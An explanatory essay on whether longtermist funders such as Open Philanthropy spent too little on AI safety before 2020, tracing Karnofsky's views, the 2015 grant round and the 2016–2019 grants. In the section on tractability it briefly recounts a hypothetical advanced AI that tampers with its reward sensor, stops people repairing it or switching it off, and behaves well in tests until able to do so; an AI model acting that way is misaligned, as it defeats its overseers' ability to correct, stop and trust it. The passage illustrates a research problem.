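# Did Longtermist Funders Spend Too Little on AI Safety Before 2020?

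## Who the funders were and what the critics claim

AI safety is work to prevent catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. It consists of governance (the laws, policies and institutions that steer how people build and use the technology) and technical research, mostly on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend). The field was tiny in 2015, when the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy took it up. According to Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), few philanthropists worked on the problem then, and there were few obvious things to fund. Over the next five years, a handful of rich donors supplied much of the money. Donors like these are called longtermist funders because they give much weight to the long-run future, and so to preventing human extinction or lasting catastrophe.

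Two OpenAI products mark the end of the period in dispute. GPT-3, unveiled in 2020, is a large language model, a program that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. This lets it write prose, answer questions and attempt many tasks it wasn't trained for. ChatGPT, a chatbot developed from that line of models, followed in late 2022 and introduced them to the general public.

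Critics argue that alignment research was less advanced at those two moments than it could have been, and that donors who had already declared AI one of the greatest risks to humanity had the money to change that. This complaint combines several accusations, and some critics who make one of them would not want what others are asking for.

### The donors

The largest donor was Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. According to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, the couple have given away more than $5 billion through the foundation, which has no staff of its own. It relied on Open Philanthropy to find grants. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). In November 2025 it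 became Coefficient Giving. By then it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014, according to its press release (Coefficient Giving 2025), to causes including global health, farm animals and AI.

"Open Philanthropy gave" is therefore shorthand. Its staff investigate and recommend grants, and Moskovitz and Tuna pay for them. Spending could fall short because too few people are looking for good grants or because the donors decline the ones on offer. The second has happened in recent years. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) mentions outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures chose not to pursue, but it doesn't show how often this happened before 2020.

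Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, made his money as one of the founding engineers of Skype. He was also an early investor in the London AI company DeepMind, and Fortune (2020) traces his worry about superhuman AI to that experience. The magazine repeats an estimate that he was worth $900 million in 2019, a small fraction of Moskovitz's fortune. Tallinn co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. A nonprofit in Berkeley distributed grants from his money until 2019, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund took over, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* says the fund had directed about $150 million to more than 300 projects by 2026. Little of that money was granted before 2020, since the fund had barely started by then.

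Tallinn also helped found and fund the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from new technologies. In January 2015 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, promised the institute $10 million for a worldwide research programme to keep AI beneficial, which the institute announced in Galef's *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (2015). Open Philanthropy also contributed, and a panel of experts chose among the applicants. University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) records a £1 million grant from the programme to two research centres, one at each university. By the following year Musk had turned his attention and much of his money to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. The institute became rich only in 2021, when it received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million.

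The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 as one of the funds through which supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers, can pool their donations. Its median AI safety grant is about $25,000, compared with about $257,000 for Open Philanthropy, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025. A grant of that size suits someone who wants to try research for six months, but does little for anyone hoping to start an institute. The fund's grantmaking picked up only in 2019.

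These donors funded one another's projects. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's income in 2022, and both Musk and Open Philanthropy funded the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants. Adding up the donors' own announcements therefore counts some dollars twice. The donors were also less independent than a list of their names suggests, so if Open Philanthropy misjudged something, the others could not always make up for it.

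### The argument in five premises

Taken apart, the case against the funders rests on these premises:

1. The funders named AI one of the greatest risks to humanity.
2. They spent little on it, relative to their means and to that judgement.
3. Good uses for more money existed.
4. More money would have put alignment further ahead by 2020–2022.
5. The funders had reason enough to act on what they knew at the time.

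Statements the funders made at the time can settle whether they ranked AI so high. For Open Philanthropy, the main evidence is a May 2016 post by its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He made the subject a major priority and called its importance an outlier among the causes his organisation had examined. He estimated at least a 10% chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. But he also wrote that the bet that year was mainly of senior staff time and "not necessarily in terms of funding", and his rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely. Critics who quote the ranking ought to quote these qualifications too. Evidence that the ranking was nominal would weaken the premise for Open Philanthropy, and evidence that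 another donor never shared the ranking would weaken it for that donor.

To show that the funders spent too little, critics need to compare the grants with both the donors' wealth and the donors' own stated view of the stakes. *An Overview* puts Moskovitz's fortune at over $12 billion, though that figure is recent and a fair test needs his wealth in each year. For the second comparison, the natural measure is the share of the donors' giving that went to AI safety. Estimates of spending across the whole field in single years from 2017 to 2020 range from about $9 million to $50 million, which looks small by either comparison. A record of steady increases under a published plan to hold money back for later would count against the critics' claim, because saving for a cause is different from neglecting it. Karnofsky also described his organisation as short of staff relative to its money, and in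 2016 it committed more senior staff time to AI safety than to any other cause it worked on.

Whether good uses for more money existed is harder to establish. The best evidence would be sound proposals that funders turned down or cut, researchers who left the field because they could not get paid, and groups that had to stop hiring. Karnofsky's post supports both sides. He thought some existing organisations had substantial room for more funding, but he saw few "shovel-ready" grants, meaning ones his staff could investigate and recommend without much work. A shortage of ready grants in 2016 would not refute the critics, because a large funder can create opportunities by paying for fellowships, university posts and new institutes, as Open Philanthropy meant to do. Evidence that it tried hard to create them and that able people still did not come would refute the critics. The record is also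 lopsided, because it may include rejected applicants but not research groups that never formed for lack of a funder.

For the premise about alignment in 2020–2022 to hold, extra money in 2016 would have had to attract or train researchers, the researchers would have had to produce methods that worked on systems like GPT-3, and companies would have had to adopt them. Each step would have had little time. A doctoral student who started in 2016 would have finished around 2020 or 2021. The critics' case is stronger if work that donors funded early on proved useful for large language models, or if a shortage of researchers held up work that was already possible. It is weaker if the useful research had to wait for the models themselves, as some people at OpenAI believed. Richard Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, recounts that Dario Amodei, who led the work on GPT-3 and later co-founded the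 rival company Anthropic, wanted a language model strong enough to hold a meaningful conversation with people about human values. On that view, a donor in 2016 could have paid for theory and training, but not for the experiments that mattered most. Ngo is suspicious of this reasoning, partly because it also justified building bigger models.

The last premise is about blame, so the relevant evidence is what a careful donor could have known in, say, 2017, from forecasts with dates on them, private memos, and warnings and the replies to them. ChatGPT came later and is no evidence for it. Karnofsky's 10% estimate supports the critics' case, since he himself argued that a 20-year window is urgent for a philanthropist, whose investments tend to pay off slowly. But his reservations support the defence. He had long given weight to the argument that AI would change so much before it became transformative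 that early technical work would be irrelevant. By 2016 he had moved away from that view, but he still thought the work could prove futile and that it "would be easy to do harm while trying to do good". A donor could in good faith believe all of this and still move slowly.

Not every critic needs every premise. Comparing what the funders said with what they spent is enough to argue that they were inconsistent. A critic who argues that their caution did harm has to defend the claims about whether good uses for the money existed and what more money would have achieved, and the evidence for these is the thinnest. If those claims are true but the funders could not reasonably have known it, the outcome was unfortunate but no one's fault, though later donors can learn from it.

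### Amount, direction and belief

People who say that the funders got AI safety wrong may be making any of three claims. One, the amount claim, is that they gave too little. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, responded to a version of it from a critic who complained of "surprisingly little funding" for technical work. He conceded that a shortage of grantmakers had held his team back, but added that when the team looked for what it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent grants ready to make. Their exchange was about years after 2020, but the same two considerations apply to 2015–2020 and support opposite conclusions about the amount claim.

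The direction claim is that the money went to the wrong people or projects. Its strongest form draws on a history by Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021. He writes that researchers who wanted to make AI safe did much to make it powerful. Several of them developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique used in ChatGPT that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Ngo thinks "alignment research" is not now reliably good for the world under any widely held definition of the term. He mainly criticises researchers and the companies that employed them, so his criticism applies to donors only to the extent that their money or reputation helped that work. He also declines to say with confidence that speeding up AI has been bad overall. The risk was already known when the grants began. In conversation notes that Open Philanthropy published as *Paul Christiano, PhD Student,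 Theory of Computing Group* (2015), Christiano, who later did much of the research Ngo describes, said that faster progress might leave society less prepared for advanced AI. He thought other considerations offset this but was highly uncertain about the net effect.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2025) makes the belief claim in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. He argues that Open Philanthropy and its allies overestimated how long advanced AI would take, underestimated its danger, and let those views determine their funding.

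A critic can hold one of these claims without the other, and the two can conflict. Suppose the effect of a funder's grants is the sum given multiplied by the average good each dollar did. Critics who make the amount claim assume that this average was positive and argue that the sum should have been larger. If the average was negative, as the harsher versions of the direction claim imply, tripling the budget would have tripled the damage. A critic who believes the grants did harm therefore can't just call for larger ones. He can consistently say that the funders gave too much to one kind of work and too little to another, but then he has to name both and show that the people actually in charge would have given extra money to the good kind. Yudkowsky is in this position. In the discussion under his post, he argues that when funders think catastrophe is distant and unlikely but pay for papers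 just in case, the papers tend to do more harm than good, so he does not want more grants on those terms.

We also can't infer from a donor's mistaken forecast which way the spending went wrong. A donor who expects transformative AI in 40 years may save his money, or he may start funding students and institutes at once because fields grow slowly, which was close to Karnofsky's own argument for philanthropy. A donor who expects it in five years may decide there is too little time to train students and back researchers at the company closest to building it. From Ngo's point of view, the second donor could do more damage, even though his forecast is perhaps better.

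### What "too slow" leaves out

When critics state their complaint briefly, they most often say that the funders were too slow. Nobody can check that claim until the critic names a period, a kind of work and an alternative.

The period matters because the field changed so much. Coefficient Giving admitted in 2025 that it had been "slow to act" as advances in AI raised the returns to technical safety work. A reader could accept this and still think the pace of spending in 2016 was sensible, because the models that raised those returns did not exist yet.

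Some criticism concerns the kind of work done rather than the size of research budgets. In 2023, a long-time reader of LessWrong, the web forum where much of the discussion of alignment takes place, asked in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* why the community had not prepared to engage with the wider world. Doubling the number of doctoral students working on alignment would have done little about that. A campaign to win over the public would not have produced an alignment technique, and it might have brought on the exaggerated press coverage and premature regulation that Karnofsky feared.

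Critics most often leave out how the money would otherwise have been used. If a dollar that Open Philanthropy did not spend on AI safety in 2017 went to global health, the critic is weighing lives saved then against a lower risk of catastrophe later, and the dispute is partly about ethics. If Open Philanthropy kept the dollar and spent it on AI safety in 2023, the dispute is about timing, and depends on whether a researcher trained early was worth more than one who could work on far better models. A more checkable complaint could be that between 2016 and 2019 Open Philanthropy should have funded several more university groups working on alignment, using money that it kept for later. Someone could test that claim by asking whether there were professors willing to lead such groups.

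## 2012–2016: AI risk becomes a declared priority

In May 2012, four years before he made AI a priority at Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky advised donors against funding the Singularity Institute, the best-known organisation working on AI risk. Yudkowsky worked at this nonprofit, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its staff feared that an AI far more intelligent than people would wipe out humanity unless its goals were compatible with human ones, and they wanted to develop a theory of such "Friendly" goals. Karnofsky, then GiveWell's co-executive director, posted his advice on LessWrong after the institute's supporters repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate it.

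### The 2012 criticism

One of Karnofsky's three main objections to the institute's argument was that switching on an AI would probably lead to disaster even if its goals had been proved Friendly. He put the chance at more than 90%, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent people had checked the proof, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

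Karnofsky also thought that the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it, and the user decides whether to take it. An agent would also carry out the action it judged best. Since practically all existing software could run as a tool, he expected the same of advanced AI, and he feared that the institute's focus on agents would increase the danger. Finally, he thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant, because AI would probably develop in ways nobody had thought of.

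The organisation didn't impress him either. It had few strong endorsements and no clear measures of success, and it had lost almost $119,000 to theft in 2009, when its budget was about $541,000. He concluded that withholding money was probably better for the institute's own mission than donating. But he considered reducing extinction risks a fairly promising cause, and suggested that donors committed to it put their money in a fund to support better organisations later. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and replied that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not clearly answered.

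Timelines played little part in this. Karnofsky listed doubt that such AI was near among several lesser objections, and wrote that he would have found the institute's case strong if those had been his only objections. Yudkowsky's claim that a forecast of distant AI governed the funding therefore doesn't fit 2012 very well. If Karnofsky made a mistake that year, it was about how people would build AI and whose opinion to trust.

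### What changed his mind

Karnofsky (2016) summarised his reversal on AI risk in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* and told the story at length in a companion document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had first encountered the idea of AI risk in 2007, and its basic logic made sense to him. By June 2010 he was writing on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject (GiveWell, 2010). He held back because almost nobody with relevant expertise seemed worried. He assumed that a subject this important would have real experts, and that they had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to make. His best guess was that those counterarguments rested on the difference between tools and agents.

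In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and began meeting people who worked on machine learning. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risks or afraid of looking unserious, and had no particular reasons for dismissing the risks. Open Philanthropy started a preliminary investigation in January 2014. By June he guessed that the lack of activity in the field was unjustified, and he hoped to make the cause a priority.

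The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom then published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication, found its message very similar to the Singularity Institute's, and expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead it won a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that there was an alignment problem. Karnofsky thought the published criticisms were weak, and he saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools. He was also learning about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards, and what he learned suggested that agents might be easier to build than tools. Reports from a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico in January 2015 finally convinced him that the experts he had been deferring to did not exist, because no established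 field covered the subject.

### Whether those years count as delay

Open Philanthropy first declared AI a priority in March 2015, within its programme on global catastrophic risks, so critics can't accuse the funders of inconsistency as far back as 2012. Karnofsky's account helps critics who argue that the funders should have recognised the risk earlier. He said *Superintelligence* taught him little that he hadn't heard before, and that he changed his mind largely because of how other people received it. Someone who had judged the arguments on their merits might have reached the same view by 2012. Karnofsky resolved to give less weight to a lack of endorsements in future, and wrote of the next such cause, "I hope to recognize it faster".

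He did not think he had been unreasonable, though. He didn't feel that he could easily have changed his mind sooner, or that he had clung to his views for bad reasons such as a wish to avoid low-status people. But he knew of no good way to check, and he granted that some people had informed themselves better with comparable effort. His judgment of his own errors is weak evidence that he was reasonable. In his favour, he had published his reasons in 2012 and invited people to criticize them, and the progress of deep learning, the method behind most recent advances in AI, did give him new evidence.

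The delay probably held back learning more than grantmaking. In 2012 there were few organisations to fund, and Karnofsky believed that the best known of them was more likely to do harm than good if it had any effect at all. A funder who took the problem seriously could still have spent that year getting to know machine learning researchers and looking for professors willing to work on it. Karnofsky said in 2012 that he would investigate extinction risks, but the AI investigation began about 20 months later, and his team then paused it to wait for the Puerto Rico conference. In 2015 he hesitated again, because Musk's gift and the publicity around it made him wonder whether the cause was still neglected. If those gaps were avoidable, he lost perhaps two years. That matters to the later dispute because field-building is slow, and starting the search for researchers late also delays funding them.

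### The 2015 grant round

The Future of Life Institute's competition was the first to seek out mainstream academics and offer them money for AI safety research. The institute planned to award about $6 million of Musk's promised $10 million in the first round. Tegmark (2015), in *AI grant results*, reported about 300 applications totaling about $100 million. Expert reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter of applicants to submit full proposals.

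*New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) announced that 37 teams would share about $7 million over up to three years. The institute kept the remaining $4 million for whichever areas proved most promising. Some teams planned to study how AI systems could learn what people want by watching their behaviour. Others worked on systems that explain their decisions, on the economic effects of AI or on human control of autonomous weapons. About one application in eight succeeded, and the grants came to about 7% of the total requested. The average request was about $330,000 and the average award about $190,000.

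Open Philanthropy supplied $1,186,000 of this. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains why. After reading the first applications with Dario Amodei, then one of their technical advisers, Open Philanthropy's staff judged that $6 million would leave a number of promising projects unfunded, and Musk had capped his contribution. His money also had to be paid out in equal parts over three years. Because most applicants wanted the same sum every year, funding any one-year or two-year projects would have left some of the later years' money unused. Open Philanthropy's grant solved this problem. Staff also worried that good researchers whose proposals failed might give up on the subject, and hoped that a successful competition would help the field grow. According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), another major reason was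 that being a potential funder would give it more say in how the competition ran.

### What the surplus of proposals shows

The $100 million is what people requested in first applications, before anyone had judged whether the work was good or relevant, so the gap between that figure and $7 million is a poor measure of unmet demand. Open Philanthropy's staff thought the proposals were strong overall, but found significantly fewer very strong ones than the institute's poll of reviewers had led them to expect. By 2017 they had also become more concerned about researchers who describe their existing work as AI safety without changing it.

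Open Philanthropy's own estimate of the gap was far smaller. It sized its grant so the competition could fund every proposal the panel judged to be among the strongest. If the panel was right, few of the proposals still unfunded after July 2015 were worth funding. Outsiders can't check the panel's judgment because the rejected proposals are confidential.

The winners' budgets are better evidence of unmet demand. Many funded projects received about $60,000 a year for three years, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected one graduate student to cost. On the reviewers' advice, the institute had told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some applicants considered withdrawing because the sums hardly justified the effort, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the low budgets were partly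 responsible and might also help explain why deep learning was under-represented among the winners, but it never asked the applicants who withdrew.

This matters to the argument about 2020 because GPT-3 was a product of deep learning. The grants may have been too small for the researchers best placed to work on its predecessors. Tripling the competition's budget while keeping the same number of winners might have helped those researchers more than funding a hundred more of the original applicants.

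About eight of the 37 projects would not have been funded without Open Philanthropy's money. According to the 2017 review, six of these had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected, judging by their first-year reports. Eight projects are too few to prove much, but the results suggest that quality did not drop sharply just below the cut-off for what Musk's money alone could have funded.

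The reviewers were less enthusiastic about the round as a whole. They picked out four projects as particularly likely to help the field grow, and nine more that probably wouldn't have happened without a grant and that Open Philanthropy might have funded itself. Eight grants went to people or groups in the effective altruism community who would probably have done similar work anyway. The reviewers said they had not evaluated the projects in depth.

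Howie Lempel, who managed the grant, thought Open Philanthropy's part in the competition had been worth the money but was less sure it had been worth his time. That fits Karnofsky's complaint about a shortage of staff. Open Philanthropy did not join the institute in another such competition. Its next five grants to the institute, the last of them in 2020, were for $100,000 to $250,000 each, according to its grants list.

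### Transformative AI and the 10% estimate

In May 2016 Karnofsky published two posts that together made the case for AI as a priority. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, dealt with what might be coming and when. Comparing AI's effects with those of the Industrial Revolution leaves much to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition of transformative AI, which a system meets if it fits any one of these descriptions:

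- It can do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that becomes the main driver of a transition on that scale.
- It can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at about the cost of employing people.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

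The term "transformative AI" is deliberately broader than "artificial general intelligence", which usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. A system that greatly accelerated one important science could count as transformative even if it were bad at many other tasks.

Karnofsky was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would support his estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. The 10% was a lower bound rather than his best guess, and it does not imply that he expected transformative AI around 2036. He gave no date by which he thought it more likely than not, and in the second post he called it quite plausible that it was over a century away.

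Karnofsky had looked at surveys of AI researchers. In the one he thought most useful, respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do most human professions by 2024 (the median answer) or 2034 (the mean). But he suspected that they had answered off the cuff, and he relied more on long conversations with Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three friends who worked in the field. The three were drawing up a list, with three other researchers, of the kinds of reasoning that AI still lacked. The list did not look especially long, and further work on deep learning might solve many of the items, though some could prove very difficult. Karnofsky thought that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough. Together, the group's views suggested a probability of 10% or more.

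He acknowledged that his friends were relatively early in their careers and were not a representative sample, but he does seem to have listened to the people closest to the technology. Berger and Oehlsen recall that the estimate "felt very bold at the time".

Without the 10% forecast, Karnofsky wrote, AI would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's causes, but not such a high priority. The forecast also weakened his old objection that early technical work would be irrelevant by the time it was needed, because methods have less time to change in 20 years than in 100. In 2012 he had rejected the argument, made by some of the Singularity Institute's supporters, that even an infinitesimal chance of success would justify a donation because the stakes were so high. Philosophers call this kind of argument Pascal's Mugging. With a forecast of 10%, reached after months of investigation,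 he could support AI safety without relying on it. For comparison, he gave meat grown from stem cells no more than a 5% chance of competing with ordinary meat within 20 years.

The estimate alone did not determine how much he should spend. A 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 would justify large grants if good researchers were waiting for money, but small ones if his staff first had to find those researchers.

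### The case for making it a priority

In the second post, Karnofsky applied his organisation's usual tests of how important, neglected and tractable a problem is. He rated the problem as important mainly because people might misuse transformative AI, for instance to build an authoritarian state or a powerful weapon, or because a capable system might accidentally cause a catastrophe by pursuing a badly specified goal. He gave less attention to unemployment and inequality, which he expected to develop gradually and do less extreme damage. He argued that the stakes more than made up for the 90% chance that none of this would matter within 20 years.

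The cause looked neglected because the organisations working on it had little contact with mainstream machine learning, whose culture gave researchers little reason to think about catastrophic risks. Karnofsky also knew of no other private donor on Musk's scale. But he admitted that the big AI companies might do all the necessary work themselves.

Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. By 2016 he could name technical problems that people could start on at once, such as making AI systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions and teaching them human values. To illustrate one, he described a program that learns to play Atari games by trying to get the highest possible score. A much more capable system acting in the real world might find that the surest way to a high score is to tamper with the sensor that reports it, and then to stop anyone from repairing the sensor or switching the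 system off. It might behave well in every test until it had learned enough to do this. Researchers could look for ways to prevent such behaviour years before anyone built a system capable of it, and even if their solutions failed, the work would train people for later.

His staff also sought out likely critics. They asked 35 AI researchers to talk and spoke with 25. They found fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, but a few prominent researchers they suspected of being sceptical had declined to talk.

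Karnofsky planned to look for ways to fund existing groups, technical research at universities and elsewhere, policy analysis, and fellowships to bring people into the field. He named no budget, no target for later years and no share of Good Ventures' money. He warned that it "could be a long time" before his organisation recommended large sums, and promised a formal review after about a year. He also wanted to get a lot of advice before any major grant and to involve leading AI researchers closely, which would slow grantmaking further.

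He had therefore told readers to expect small grants in 2016, and their size can't show that he was insincere about the stakes. The posts commit him to more in the years that followed, because he justified the heavy investment of senior staff time by saying it would better position Open Philanthropy to find outstanding grants. He attributed the small sums to a shortage of staff and of grants that were ready to make, not to a plan to save Good Ventures' money for a better moment.

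### The complaint that there was too much AI

In 2015 the funders also faced the opposite criticism, that AI risk was getting too much attention. Dylan Matthews, a Vox journalist sympathetic to effective altruism, attended the movement's conference at Google's campus in Mountain View that summer. He came away worried that a movement that had begun with global poverty was turning to computer science research meant to prevent an AI apocalypse. NextBillion's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) reprinted the opening of his article. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) summarised his explanation that white men from the technology industry dominated the movement and that its concerns reflected their class and interests.

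Matthews also attacked the arithmetic. *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (Ball, 2021) quotes his account of people at the conference telling him that even a minute chance of reducing the risk from AI outweighed relieving poverty, because 10^52 people might live in the future. With that many potential lives, cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10^40 would save a trillion lives on average. Matthews replied that one could defend just about anything this way. The estimate of 10^52 lives was Bostrom's, and *Stop Adding Zeroes* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) quotes Matthews explaining that it assumes humanity learns to travel between solar systems and to emulate human brains in computers.

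Effective altruists answered within months. *A response to Matthews on AI risk* disputed his facts and background research. In *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves*, Wiblin (2015) pointed out that the first people to worry about AI were more often mathematicians, philosophers or interdisciplinary researchers than computer scientists.

The article's criticism largely did not apply to Open Philanthropy, since Karnofsky had rejected the same arithmetic three years earlier, as had prominent people at the Singularity Institute. Matthews's suspicion that like-minded people had persuaded one another was more accurate. In 2016 Karnofsky listed the danger of an "echo chamber" of close advisers and effective altruists among his reservations. But when the article appeared, Open Philanthropy's contribution to the grant round was less than $1.2 million, so a reader who concluded that the movement's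 money was going to AI would have been misled about its largest donor.

According to henryaj's *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, Matthews now thinks he was wrong about AI, and wrong to have dismissed the danger because it sounded weird. Karnofsky had made a similar admission in 2016, although he insisted that he had at least examined the strange idea before rejecting it. henryaj is not sure that the people who were right did much good, because some of them went on to build the technology they feared.

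The episode is a limited defence of the funders. In 2015, an informed and friendly observer could think that effective altruists cared too much about AI, so a donor who spent heavily on it would have risked ridicule. But Matthews was reporting on a conference, while Open Philanthropy had started investigating the subject a year and a half earlier and had already concluded that the risk was real.

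## 2016–2019: The main grants and the reasons for their size

In May 2016 Karnofsky warned that it could be a long time before Open Philanthropy recommended large sums for AI. Ten months later it announced $30 million for OpenAI, and in January 2019 it committed $55 million to a new think tank in Washington. Those two grants make up $85 million of the $103 million in this table. Groups that existed mainly to study alignment got much less.

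| Recipient | Date | Amount | Length | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | August 2016 | $5.6 million | 5 years | $1.1 million |
| MIRI | 2016 | $0.5 million | 1 year | $0.5 million |
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30 million | 3 years | $10 million |
| Mila, Montreal | July 2017 | $2.4 million | 4 years | $0.6 million |
| MIRI | October 2017 | $3.75 million | 3 years | $1.25 million |
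| AI Fellowship, first class | 2018 | $1.2 million | 5 years | $0.25 million |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | January 2019 | $55 million | 5 years | $11 million |
| MIRI | February 2019 | $2.7 million | 2 years | $1.3 million |
| AI Fellowship, second class | May 2019 | $2.3 million | 5 years | $0.5 million |

### MIRI

Karnofsky had advised donors in 2012 not to give to MIRI. In 2016, after a long review, Open Philanthropy decided to give the institute $500,000 for one year. It had considered grants ranging from nothing to $1.5 million a year. Two years at $1.5 million would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more researchers.

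MIRI submitted five recent papers and results from its main research programme, Agent Foundations, which uses mathematics to work out how a highly reliable reasoner would think. Four of them dealt with logical uncertainty, or how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or disprove. Open Philanthropy asked Amodei, Christiano, Olah and Steinhardt to assess the papers and commissioned reviews from eight academics. Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

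Most reviewers found the work technically difficult but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed even if it had made real progress, because they lacked the time to discuss the work enough.

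Open Philanthropy gave money anyway, partly because it wasn't sure it could judge the work. Christiano had thought about these problems longer than the other advisers, and he tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. The institute had also written about the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, and the advisers generally agreed that this deserved some support. But Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem. It chose the sum that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". Even so, the grant was the largest the institute had received, as MIRI (2016) announced.

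A year later Open Philanthropy raised its support to $3.75 million over three years, or two and a half times as much per year. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* attributes the change largely to one very favourable review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for handling logical uncertainty, by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation. In 2016 only Dewey and Christiano had reviewed an early version of this work, which MIRI wanted to keep confidential. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical on balance because of its advisers' opinions, but it now put more weight on the chance that the research would prove extremely valuable. It had also made other AI grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement. The review wouldn't have been enough on its own, but its influence on the decision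 suggests that the 2016 figure rested on a shaky judgement.

The 2019 grant was in addition to this. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $7.7 million.

MIRI is the clearest case from these years of a funding gap that Open Philanthropy knowingly left open. It left the gap because it doubted MIRI's research, so critics who cite this case need to show that the research deserved more funding.

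### Berkeley and Montreal

Open Philanthropy had fewer doubts about Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor who co-wrote one of the most widely used AI textbooks. It knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was as focused on the risks of advanced AI. Its $5.6 million helped him launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI to study topics including how a machine could infer people's values from their behaviour. Staff expected a well-funded centre at a major university to make AI safety a normal part of machine learning and to give curious researchers somewhere to learn about it. They were also studying how earlier philanthropists had built academic fields, and found that successful efforts very often included funding new centres.

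Russell thought the centre could spend $1.5–2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. The grant from Open Philanthropy averaged $1.1 million a year. Open Philanthropy knew of no other donor likely to give the centre much soon, and Russell had already committed most of his existing research money. A possible grant from the National Science Foundation was months away and far from certain. Open Philanthropy listed no reservations, but it gave only a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

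The centre evidently did well enough for Open Philanthropy to keep funding it. The funder added $200,000 for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and in January 2021 it renewed its support with about $12 million over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. The renewal more than doubled its yearly support.

This case supports the claim that funders spent too little more strongly than MIRI's does, because Open Philanthropy trusted Russell and still gave far less than he thought the centre could eventually use. But $7 million was a forecast, and a new centre has to find professors and students before it can spend that much. Critics would have a stronger argument if they asked why the large increase did not come until 2021.

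The grantees in Montreal named the sum themselves. Yoshua Bengio, who led the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (Mila), one of the leading academic groups in deep learning, said he could productively use another $400,000 a year for AI safety research. His colleagues Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup estimated that they could use $200,000 a year between them. Open Philanthropy (2017) gave them the full $600,000 a year for four years. Many of the most talented people in machine learning spent time in Bengio's laboratory before moving elsewhere, so Open Philanthropy hoped to reach future researchers as well as pay for research.

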